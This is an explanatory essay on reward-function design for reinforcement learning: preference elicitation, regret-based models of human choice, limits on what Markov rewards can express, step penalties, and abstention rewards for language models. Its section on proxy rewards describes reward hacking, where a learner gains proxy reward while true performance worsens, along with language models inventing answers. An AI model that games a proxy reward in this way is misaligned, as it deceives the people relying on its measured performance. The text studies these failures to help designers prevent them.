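Mixtures can also expose a fault in what the designer has chosen to measure. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers towards the destination. One taxi always drops its passengers halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Both cover half the distance on average, so they earn the same average reward. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels, and most passengers would presumably agree, since being stranded halfway is often worse than never leaving. A designer who assumed that half a trip was worth half as much as a full one could have asked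 people to rank a full trip, half a trip and no trip without noticing the problem.

### Asking people for a ranking

People find it hard to score outcomes consistently but often find it easy to say which of two is better, so the designer can begin by comparing pairs. Eight outcomes make 28 pairs, few enough to ask about every one. A sorting procedure would need at most 17 comparisons, but asking about all 28 can reveal contradictions, such as someone preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

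The comparisons should describe outcomes in terms that people understand. Knox recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. For example, if the reward is −1 for each step until the goal, the expected return is minus the average time to reach it. People can say how long they are willing to wait for a parcel, but few have a view on whether a return of −14 is much worse than −12.

Next, the designer finds the indifference points. The designer picks a certain outcome, usually what happens if the system does nothing or acts cautiously, and compares it with a gamble between something better and something worse. For the delivery robot, the designer might ask whether the customer would prefer a certain late delivery or a gamble that gives a prompt delivery with probability p and a broken parcel otherwise. If the customer prefers the late delivery at p = 0.5, the designer tries 0.75, and continues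 halving the remaining range. Seven answers locate the indifference point to within one percentage point.

These answers can show that a designer's earlier numbers were wrong. The designer in the first example valued prompt delivery at 10, late delivery at 6 and a broken parcel at −20. Those numbers imply indifference at p = 26/30, or 0.867, so the designer would accept up to 13 broken parcels in a hundred to have the rest arrive promptly instead of late. A shop that sells glassware would probably refuse, even though it ranks the outcomes in the same order.

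The designer can also use one answer to check others. With the same numbers, leaving the robot in the depot is as good as a gamble with a 0.667 chance of prompt delivery and a broken parcel otherwise. It should therefore also be as good as a gamble with a 0.667/0.867 = 0.77 chance of late delivery and a broken parcel otherwise. If the designer asks about that second gamble separately and the person says 0.95, at least one of the three answers doesn't reflect what the person wants, and all three are worth revisiting.

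Such conflicts are common, because people don't treat certainty as just another probability. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. A designer who always offers a certain outcome as one option may record a distaste for risk that comes partly from the form of the question, so some questions should compare two gambles. Very small probabilities are also hard to judge. "One crash in 20 years of commuting" is probably easier for most people to understand than p = 0.9999.

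### What a comparison of two clips means

Designers often learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. To do so they need an assumption about what people are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed that people judge a clip by its **partial return**, the total reward received during the clip. If clip 1 has partial return R₁ and clip 2 has R₂, the probability that a person chooses clip 1 is then

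1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

They propose that people judge **regret** instead, meaning how much worse the behaviour in the clip was than the best available. Let V(s) be the return that an optimal policy would get from situation s onwards. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start of clip) − [partial return + V(end of clip)]

and the probability of choosing clip 1 has the same form as before, with regret₂ − regret₁ in place of R₁ − R₂.

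Suppose a robot loses one point per move and is five moves from its goal. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in another it makes two moves away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so on the usual assumption people should choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, and people should choose the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has scraped the wall and escaped. The car that scraped the wall has the lower partial return, but it did as well as it could from a bad position.

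If people judge by regret and the designer assumes partial return, the learned reward will be wrong. In the grid example, the designer sees people choose the approaching clip 98% of the time and concludes that its two moves earned 4 more points than the two retreating moves. A reward of 0 for each move towards the goal and −2 for each move away would fit these choices. Knox uses a similar reward, with −1 in place of −2, as an example of misalignment, because it goes wrong if somebody moves the goal. A reward of 2 for approaching and 0 for retreating would also fit the choices, but it would bring back the loophole of stepping back and forth for ever.

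Even if people judge by partial return, their choices between clips of equal length can leave the reward undetermined. Adding 2 points to every move changes the reward from −1 to +1 per move, but the difference between two such clips stays the same as long as the robot doesn't reach the goal in either. The robot should hurry to the goal if it gets −1 per move and stay away from it if it gets +1. Knox and colleagues prove that partial-return choices can fail to identify the right reward in this and two other situations. They also prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies.

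A designer who expects an imperfect policy needs more than a guarantee about optimal ones. If people's choices follow the formula above exactly, the choice probabilities reveal the size of each regret as well as the order. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is the best possible return minus the regret it accumulates on average, so the regrets are enough to rank every policy. But real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, and choices without any randomness would reveal only which clip had less regret.

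Knox and colleagues also collected choices from people watching a task on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned from it led to policies that served people's interests better. This supports the regret reading in a small task where viewers can tell a good move from a bad one. People who can't recognise a good chess move or a sound proof can't judge how far another falls short of it. People may also disagree when luck is involved, for example about whether a winning lottery ticket was a good purchase. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that instructions and interfaces can influence which they judge.

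The designer can avoid much of this difficulty by showing people complete episodes that begin in the same situation. The two readings then agree if luck plays no part. If luck does affect the outcome, the designer should ask people to judge what happened and should work out the probabilities separately.

### How well non-experts write rewards

A designer could let the people concerned write the reward themselves instead of asking them for comparisons. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can do this in *Goals vs. Rewards*. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end and a reward by giving points to actions in particular circumstances. A goal counted as correct if it matched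 the right list of facts, and a reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

The participants got 47% of the rewards right (21 of 45) but only 18% of the goals (8 of 45), which surprised the researchers. They usually went wrong by including a fact that was true during the task but not at the end. For example, a participant might tick "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot has put it down by the end, and that tick makes the goal impossible to achieve. Five new participants then saw videos that highlighted facts as they stopped being true, and they got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In another version, which used only the suitcase task and gave points for facts without reference to actions, both figures were 67%.

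So the large gap in the main study probably came from the presentation. Participants still took less time to write a goal than a reward, averaging 82 seconds against 149, and rated the rewards as more demanding. Rani and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because the tasks were simple, with about six or seven facts each, and involved no chance.

This success rate probably overstates how well the participants would rank imperfect outcomes. The study counted a reward as correct if the best behaviour under it was right, and did not check how the reward ranked failures. A participant could have written something like Reward 2 from the delivery example and been counted as correct. A goal would help even less with ranking failures, because it only separates success from failure and treats a suitcase in the wrong room the same as one at the bottom of the stairs.

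People did much better at reading a reward than at writing one. Another 15 participants saw a finished goal or reward and picked the behaviour it would produce from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This suggests that an engineer could draft the reward and show the people concerned how it ranks pairs of likely outcomes, so that they can object where the ranking is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether non-experts are as good at spotting a misranked failure as at recognising the best behaviour.

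### When people disagree or cannot compare

Some disagreements come from different expectations. A customer who objects to late deliveries may accept them after learning that the alternative is more broken parcels. Others remain because people have different interests. A driving policy affects groups such as passengers, pedestrians, local residents, manufacturers and regulators. Knox and colleagues point out that these groups' interests may deserve different weights in different places. The designer can write a separate reward for each setting, or one reward that takes the setting into account.

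Majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver late, leave the parcel with a neighbour, or return it to the depot. The customer's order of preference is neighbour, late delivery, depot. The neighbour's is late delivery, depot, neighbour. The delivery company's is depot, neighbour, late delivery. Majorities of two to one therefore prefer the neighbour to late delivery, late delivery to the depot, and the depot to the neighbour. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because the first option would need a higher expected return than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first.

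It is safer to start by keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, which economists call Pareto ranking, and leaving the other pairs unranked. It is already useful to know that everyone ranks a broken parcel last, even if they never agree about the neighbour.

A single person may also be unable to choose between two outcomes. Philosophers have a simple test for whether such a person thinks the two are equally good. Suppose someone can't decide between a robot that wakes the household at six and one that leaves the parcel out in the drizzle. If they thought the two were equally good, a small refund for being woken should make them choose the first robot. If they still can't decide, either they find the outcomes incomparable or they haven't yet worked out what they think. Preference data sets often lose this distinction. In the format that Knox and colleagues describe, "no preference"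 becomes half a vote for each clip, which pushes the learned reward towards giving both the same value. It is better to record "equal" and "can't say" as different answers, and to leave the "can't say" answers out of the training data.

The designer doesn't have to settle every open pair. If one of the two outcomes is unreachable, their order hardly matters. Otherwise, the designer can draft a reward for each possible order and train with each. The question can stay open if the results are the same. If they differ, someone responsible for the system has to choose an order, and should record the choice and the reasons so that others can challenge it. The designer can also train a set of policies suited to different priorities and leave the choice among them until afterwards, which Knox and colleagues suggest for costs that change over time, such as the price of fuel. People can then compare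 finished policies instead of hypothetical ones, though they still have to decide whose priorities the chosen policy will follow.

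## Checking whether a reward function can express the ranking

After ranking the likely outcomes, the designer looks for a reward function whose expected returns put them in the same order, but one may not exist. If only the best policy mattered, there would always be a suitable reward function, at least when that policy makes no random choices. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe one that works in any finite environment, giving a reward of 0 for each action the chosen policy would take and −1 for any other action. But this reward ranks all other policies by how often and how early they depart from the chosen one. This is a form of ranking by resemblance to the ideal, which went wrong for the clumsy block-stacking robot.

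The recipe uses an ordinary reward function, called a **Markov** reward. The reward for a step depends on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but not on anything earlier.

### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues study three forms that the designer's wishes could take. One is a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, a reward expresses the set if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return and every other policy has a lower return. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can have different returns, as long as each one has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

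Another form is an order over policies. The designer says that some policies are better than others or equally good, and may leave other pairs uncompared. The last form is an order over trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in a single run. For example, a designer could ask a robot to reach its goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

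The order over policies is usually the most useful for a designer who expects an imperfect policy. A set of acceptable policies doesn't distinguish between failures, and an order over trajectories doesn't determine how to rank mixtures of outcomes.

### Turning the ranking into linear constraints

Suppose the delivery robot makes a round trip. It can take the main road or a back lane on the way out, and again on the way back. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the way back counts for 0.9 of its face value. For any policy, define the **visit frequency** of a situation s and action a as

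ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · (probability that the robot is in s and takes a at step t)

where t starts at 0. The four policies without randomness have these visit frequencies:

| Policy (out, back) | Out by main road | Out by lane | Back by main road | Back by lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, main | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Main, lane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lane, main | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lane, lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

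A policy's expected return is the reward for each situation and action, multiplied by its visit frequency and added up:

expected return = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) = R · ρ

The last expression is the *dot product* of two lists of numbers, the rewards and the visit frequencies. The visit frequencies don't depend on the reward, so the designer can work them out first and treat the rewards as unknowns. "Policy 1 is better than policy 2" then becomes the linear inequality R · ρ₁ > R · ρ₂, and a tie becomes an equation.

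Abel and colleagues use these inequalities to build a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. For a ranking from policy 1 (best) to policy n (worst), the program can take this form:

maximise ε

subject to R · ρ₁ ≥ R · ρ₂ + ε, R · ρ₂ ≥ R · ρ₃ + ε, and so on down to policy n,

with every reward between −1 and 1.

ε is the minimum gap in return between neighbouring policies in the ranking. Without it, a reward of zero for everything would satisfy all the constraints, because every policy would have a return of 0. The rewards also need limits, because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so ε could otherwise grow forever. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards that produce it express the ranking, and if it is zero, no Markov reward does.

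Suppose the designer ranks main–lane first, then main–main, then lane–lane, then lane–main. The program can give rewards of 1 for going out by the main road, −1 for going out by the lane, −0.56 for coming back by the main road and 0.56 for coming back by the lane. The four returns are then about 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, in that order, with a gap of about 1 between neighbours.

With three actions and twenty situations, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, too many to compare. When the goal is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues avoid most of this work by comparing each acceptable policy only with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single situation. A designer with a short list of reachable policies needs even fewer constraints, such as seven to rank eight policies. In a large task, the designer can write the reward as a weighted sum of a few measured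 features, such as distance covered and parcels broken, and solve for the weights. If no weights produce the ranking, a feature may be missing.

### A ranking that no reward expresses

Now suppose the robot carries an advertisement that the designer wants shown on both roads. The robot should go out on one road and come back on the other, in either order, so the acceptable policies are main–lane and lane–main.

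This is a version of the counterexample that Abel and colleagues use, with two situations, two actions, and a requirement to act differently in the two situations. Write m₁ and l₁ for the rewards for the main road and the lane on the way out, and m₂ and l₂ for the rewards on the way back. The returns are

main–lane: m₁ + 0.9 l₂

lane–main: l₁ + 0.9 m₂

main–main: m₁ + 0.9 m₂

lane–lane: l₁ + 0.9 l₂

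The two acceptable policies have a combined return of m₁ + l₁ + 0.9 m₂ + 0.9 l₂, and so do the two unacceptable policies. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger than the second. Since the totals are equal, no choice of the four rewards works, even under the looser definition. If the two acceptable policies tie for first, all four policies must tie.

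The totals match because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two acceptable policies has the same visit frequencies as one that tosses a coin to choose between the two unacceptable ones. On each road, both robots go each way half the time. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value depends only on these frequencies, so both robots have the same value. The linear program fails for the same reason in general. By a standard result on linear inequalities, a ranking without ties is inexpressible exactly when some mixture of the better policies in its comparisons has the same visit frequencies as the corresponding worse policies mixed with the same weights.

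In the round trip, the robot's choice of road doesn't affect which situation comes next. Abel and colleagues point out that their counterexample holds for every discount factor and every rule for moving between the two situations. They explain that a Markov reward can't make the best action in one situation depend on which of the best actions the robot takes in the other.

The same sum also shows how the two definitions of acceptability differ. Suppose every round trip is acceptable except lane–lane. The strict definition requires the other three to have equal returns, but because the totals match, lane–lane must then have that return too, so no reward function can satisfy it. A reward of 1 for the main road in either direction satisfies the looser definition, since it gives lane–lane a return of 0 and every other policy at least 0.9.

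Such failures are common in small environments. Of the 24 ways to rank the four round trips without ties, only eight are expressible, because the two pairs can have equal totals only if the best and worst policies are in the same pair. Skalse and colleagues found that 12 of the 24 orders were expressible in another environment with two situations, where the action determines the next situation. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every condition, and inexpressible sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

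The original theorem is that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as though it were true of every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one situation and two actions, for example, the designer can accept the first action, the second, or both, and a reward function exists for each choice.

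### When a higher score means a worse policy

A designer who can't write down the exact objective may train on a simpler **proxy** reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. A learner that moves from π to π′ gains proxy reward while the result gets worse. The definition doesn't assume that the learner finds the optimum, or even a local optimum.

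Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable as long as the robot makes no random choices. A higher proxy score then means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for any loss from skipping the kitchen.

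This changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher (0.5 versus 0), but the true reward ranks it lower (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, moving in some other directions raises one return and lowers the other. From a point with room on every side, a small enough step in such a direction leads to another possible policy.

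Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

If the designer considers only a finite set of policies, the result reverses. As long as at least two of the policies have different visit frequencies, every true reward has a proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial, and that never reverses its ranking of any two policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Some pair of policies must swap places along the way, and just before the first swap that pair must tie. The reward at that point ties policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the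 order of any pair. This guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the one a designer writes may still be hackable.

Hackability is a strict test because a single reversed pair fails it, even if the two policies are almost equally good or no learner would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. Its proxy would rank doing so too low, but the robot is very unlikely to discover this option while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by other researchers in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A hackable proxy may therefore work well enough, and the designer has to find out whether training could reach the policies in the reversed pairs.

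### What a short list of policies changes

If training can reach only eight policies, the designer only has to rank those eight. If there are many situations and the policies differ in many ways, a mixture of some policies is unlikely to exactly match a mixture of others. A suitable reward will then usually exist, even though no proxy could safely replace the true reward over all policies.

Each training run returns a slightly different policy from the one listed, so each entry in the ranking stands for a group of similar policies. The gap ε determines how much these policies can vary without changing the ranking. Let δ be the total difference in visit frequencies between a listed policy and the one training returns. With rewards between −1 and 1, this difference changes the return by at most δ, so two neighbours in the ranking keep their order if ε is greater than 2δ. In the round-trip example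 with a gap of 1, each policy could take the wrong road one time in eight on each leg (δ = 0.475) without changing the order.

Leaving a policy off the list is more serious. Suppose that no listed policy drives through the customer's flower beds. Driving through them then has a visit frequency of zero in every constraint, so the program can assign it any reward from −1 to 1 without affecting the gap. If the solver returns 1 and the robot later discovers the flower beds, it will learn to drive through them. The damage has no upper limit because the designer never specified the omitted policy's value.

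An omitted policy can also combine familiar actions in a new way. Suppose the cleaning robot's list contains only doing nothing, cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic and bedroom, and cleaning all three rooms. Rewards of 5 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen rank these four policies correctly. If the robot then learns to clean only the bedroom and kitchen, it earns 2, less than the 5 it would earn for cleaning only the attic, even though the designer values cleaning those two rooms twice as much.

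The degenerate policies that the designer wrote by hand help because they constrain the rewards for actions that no training run has tried. The designer can also give the lowest allowed reward to every action that no listed policy takes. This guards against harmful surprises, but it makes the learner less likely to discover good behaviour that the designer didn't foresee.

The visit frequencies also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If the robot will work in several towns, the designer should calculate the frequencies for each town and put all the constraints into one program. A reward that passes this check may still be hard to learn from, because the analysis ignores how the reward affects training.

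### Changes that leave the whole ranking intact

Many different rewards give the same ranking, which lets a designer simplify or rescale a reward without starting again. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the changes that are always safe:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential-based shaping, which chooses a number Φ for each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step. This shifts the return of every run from the same starting point by the same amount.
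- Moving reward between the situations that might follow an action, without changing the average reward for that action. If a traffic light is green half the time, a reward of 2 for finding it green and 0 for finding it red can become 1 in both cases.

In a finite environment where every situation is reachable, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this. The traffic-light change preserves expected returns but alters the returns of individual runs, so a designer who has also ranked single runs should avoid it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling together are equivalent to multiplying every run's return by the same positive number and adding a constant, so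 they also preserve the order of single runs.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if all runs last equally long. In a task that never ends, adding c to every step raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ). If the robot can end the episode early, the constant also rewards or punishes it for continuing. This is why changing −1 per move to +1 per move made the grid robot avoid its goal. Clipping large rewards or taking their logarithm can also change the ranking.

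The designer also cannot tell whether two rewards rank policies the same way by checking how close their values are. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same. A reward whose values all lie between -0.001 and 0.001 is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

### What to do when no reward fits

The easiest remedy is to remove a requirement from the ranking. If the designer of the advertising robot accepts a single route, such as out by the main road and back by the lane, the rewards calculated earlier will work. The designer gives up only the claim that the opposite route is just as good. When the linear program fails, the designer can look for the comparisons that conflict and drop the least important one.

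If the designer wants both routes to count, the robot's state can include which road it took on the way out. "On the way back" then becomes two situations, one for each outward road, and a reward of 1 for switching roads gives both acceptable routes a return of 0.9 and the others 0. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) generalises this with a monitor that tracks the relevant history. When the monitor's memory is added to the state, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the best possible result. The drawback is that there are more situations to learn about.

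**A reward that depends on history.** The designer can put the memory into the reward without showing it to the robot. A robot that picks its outward road at random would then earn 1 for taking the lane on some return trips and 0 on others, and could not tell these trips apart. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a suitable history-dependent reward exists whenever the designer's preferences over gambles between histories satisfy the four standard axioms of utility theory. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mix of those two must be exactly as good as it. The designer can then assign each history a utility and reward each step by the increase in utility it brings,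 although calculating that increase may require the full history.

Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for a Markov reward. Under this axiom, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. The preferences for the advertising robot violate it, because the robot should come back by the lane if it went out by the main road, and by the main road if it went out by the lane. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, a Markov reward exists, though its discount factor may have to vary from step to step.

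History is less of a problem for language models, because the current state already includes the prompt and everything the model has written so far. A reward at the end can therefore rank complete answers to a prompt in any order, but it still can't express a preference for variety. If a designer wants two greetings to appear equally often, the expected reward of that mixture is the average of the two greetings' rewards, so it can't be higher than both.

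**Constraints and several objectives.** Suppose a delivery company wants to make as many deliveries as possible, provided at least 99% of parcels arrive intact. Policy A makes 10 deliveries a day with 100% intact, policy B makes 12 with 99%, and policy C makes 14 with 98%. The company prefers B to A, and A to C. But B is halfway between A and C on both measures, so any weighted sum of the measures gives B a score halfway between theirs and never scores B above both.

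*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on several rewards, then some fixed weighting of those rewards can too. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express thresholds, or rules that put one objective strictly ahead of another or judge a policy by its worst score. For a short list of policies, the linear program might still find a reward that ranks B first if B happens to use different streets. But that reward would be rewarding the streets, so the ranking could fail as soon as the robot changed its route. It is better to keep the measures separate and use a training algorithm that accepts constraints or several objectives.

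Other formal languages for objectives also have gaps. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them by which rankings each can express. *Reward machines*, which add a finite memory to an ordinary reward, can handle the advertising robot. But they can't express every ranking with a sharp boundary, because a very small change in a policy can only slightly change its score. Formulas in *linear temporal logic* can state that something must always or eventually happen. Each formula is either true or false of a run, however, so in an environment without chance it can't put three non-random policies in strict order. Scoring a policy by its long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only at the start. Another approach makes the objective depend on the policy's action probabilities, much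 as a KL penalty does.

Subramani and colleagues found no language that could express most of the rankings the others can and was also easy to train on with current methods. They suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable in general, but they leave the question open. If a reward function fails to express only one comparison, adding a little memory or a single constraint is therefore more practical than adopting the most general language.

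## Choosing the sizes of rewards and penalties

As the driving rewards showed, a reward function can rank single outcomes correctly and still misrank policies that lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. The sizes of the rewards determine how much risk of the worst outcome a policy may take for a better chance of the best one, and how much delay is worth accepting for safety. A designer who has asked people for their indifference points knows some of these tradeoffs. Others are set by numbers that look unimportant, such as the reward for an ordinary step.

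### How a step penalty can make lava attractive

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a robot should reach a goal and avoid obstacles. One example is a small textbook grid where the episode ends when the robot reaches either a goal cell or a lava cell. Every other cell is background. Most designers would give the goal the highest reward, the background less, and the lava least. Suppose the rewards are 0, −0.9 and −1, and γ = 0.9.

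Let w be the return from wandering in the background for ever, which is r_background/(1 − γ). A run that spends t steps in the background and then ends in a cell with reward r has a return of

w(1 − γᵗ) + γᵗr = w + γᵗ(r − w)

If r is higher than w, the sooner the episode ends the better, and if r is lower, the robot should put off the ending for as long as it can. With these rewards w is −9, so even ending in lava, at −1, is better than wandering. Stepping into lava after one step has a return of −1.8, which is higher than the return of about −3.7 for walking to a goal five steps away.

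Zhou and colleagues' rule prevents this by putting endless wandering between the two endings:

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

Rewards of −2 for lava, −0.1 for background and 0 for the goal satisfy the rule, because they make w −1. The five-step walk to the goal now has a return of −0.41, and the one-step route to lava has a return of −1.9. The rule also depends on the discount factor. If the designer later raises γ to 0.99 so that distant rewards count for more, w becomes −10 and lava is attractive again.

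### What the rule guarantees

When moves don't always go in the intended direction, the designer also needs a way to compare policies that sometimes reach the goal and sometimes end in the lava. Zhou and colleagues say that one policy *dominates* another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some time step it is strictly better on one of the two. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked. In the textbook grid, always moving right is slightly more likely to reach the goal than always moving left, but also more likely to end in lava, so neither dominates.

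Let gₜ and oₜ be the probabilities of reaching a goal or an obstacle at exactly step t. Averaging the formula above over all runs gives an expected return of

w + (r_goal − w) · Σ gₜγᵗ − (w − r_obstacle) · Σ oₜγᵗ

Under the rule, both brackets are positive. Since γᵗ shrinks with time, reaching goals sooner raises the first sum and reaching obstacles later lowers the second. A policy that dominates another therefore has a higher return, so no policy can dominate the one with the highest return.

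The theorem in *Tiered Reward* covers only policies that maximise the return. The same calculation also shows that a dominated policy never has a higher return than one that dominates it. Training can still stop at a dominated policy, such as one that wanders forever when a safe route to the goal exists.

Putting the three rewards in the intuitive order, with lava below background and background below the goal, gives no such protection. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards in that order, and 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy in the textbook grid. The share would change with another grid or another range of random numbers. The rule is stricter than necessary. Rewards of −1, −0.1 and 1 fail it because wandering and lava both come to −1, yet the resulting policy in that grid is Pareto-optimal.

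### Setting the price of risk

The rule allows any lava reward below w, but the designer's choice within that range greatly affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the background is still −0.1, the goal 0 and γ 0.9, and the robot can make a dash that ends at the goal with probability p and in lava otherwise. Lava rewards of −2 and −100 both satisfy the rule, but the dash beats wandering forever whenever p is above 0.5 if lava is −2, and only when p is above 0.99 if lava is −100.

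Lava's reward also determines how much danger the robot will accept to save time. Compare a certain arrival after ten steps with a dash that ends after five. With lava at −2, the dash has the higher expected return as long as the risk of lava is below about 20%. With lava at −100, the risk has to be below about 0.4%. The designer can work backwards from what people say. If they are indifferent between wandering and a dash that succeeds with probability p, then

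r_obstacle = (w − p · r_goal)/(1 − p)

Designers can check the sizes they chose by asking people how much risk they would accept to finish sooner. If the rewards make a 0.4% risk worth taking to save five steps, but people would not accept that risk, the penalty, the discount factor or the step reward needs to change. A large penalty can also hinder training, because a robot that often fails at first may learn to stand still.

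### Rewards for a model that cannot always be right

A language model that answers factual questions also has a cautious option, which is to say "I don't know". Most people would rank this below a correct answer and above a wrong one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep inventing answers partly because the usual scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability c of being right earns c on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever c is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit.

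They propose choosing a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error earns −t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is above t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.2, so it should answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Any penalty above zero puts the three outcomes in the same order, and its size sets the threshold.

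The threshold is another indifference point, and people will want different thresholds for a pub quiz and a question about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating it in the instructions for each question, so that one model can do well at every threshold. *TIAR* (2026) describes a training scheme in which the user supplies the threshold t and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, this scheme leads to the same choices as Kalai and colleagues' rewards, because subtracting 2t − 1 from all three rewards and dividing by 2 − 2t gives theirs. It also keeps the rewards between −1 and 1, while theirs require a penalty of 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

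### Training on an error penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which correspond to a threshold of 0.5. The paper reports training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on factual questions with retrieved documents. When the reward treated abstaining as an error, the model answered 60.3% of the test questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly. With the three-way reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The three-way reward therefore reduced correct answers by less than 4 percentage points and wrong answers by about 20.

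They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two rewards at 1 and −1. The second column of the table follows from the rewards, and the other columns show what the trained models did.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
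| 0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which assumes that an error should subtract 1 point. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 prevented 3.6 errors per hundred questions but lost 6.1 correct answers, which is worthwhile if an error subtracts 3 points, but not if it subtracts 1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

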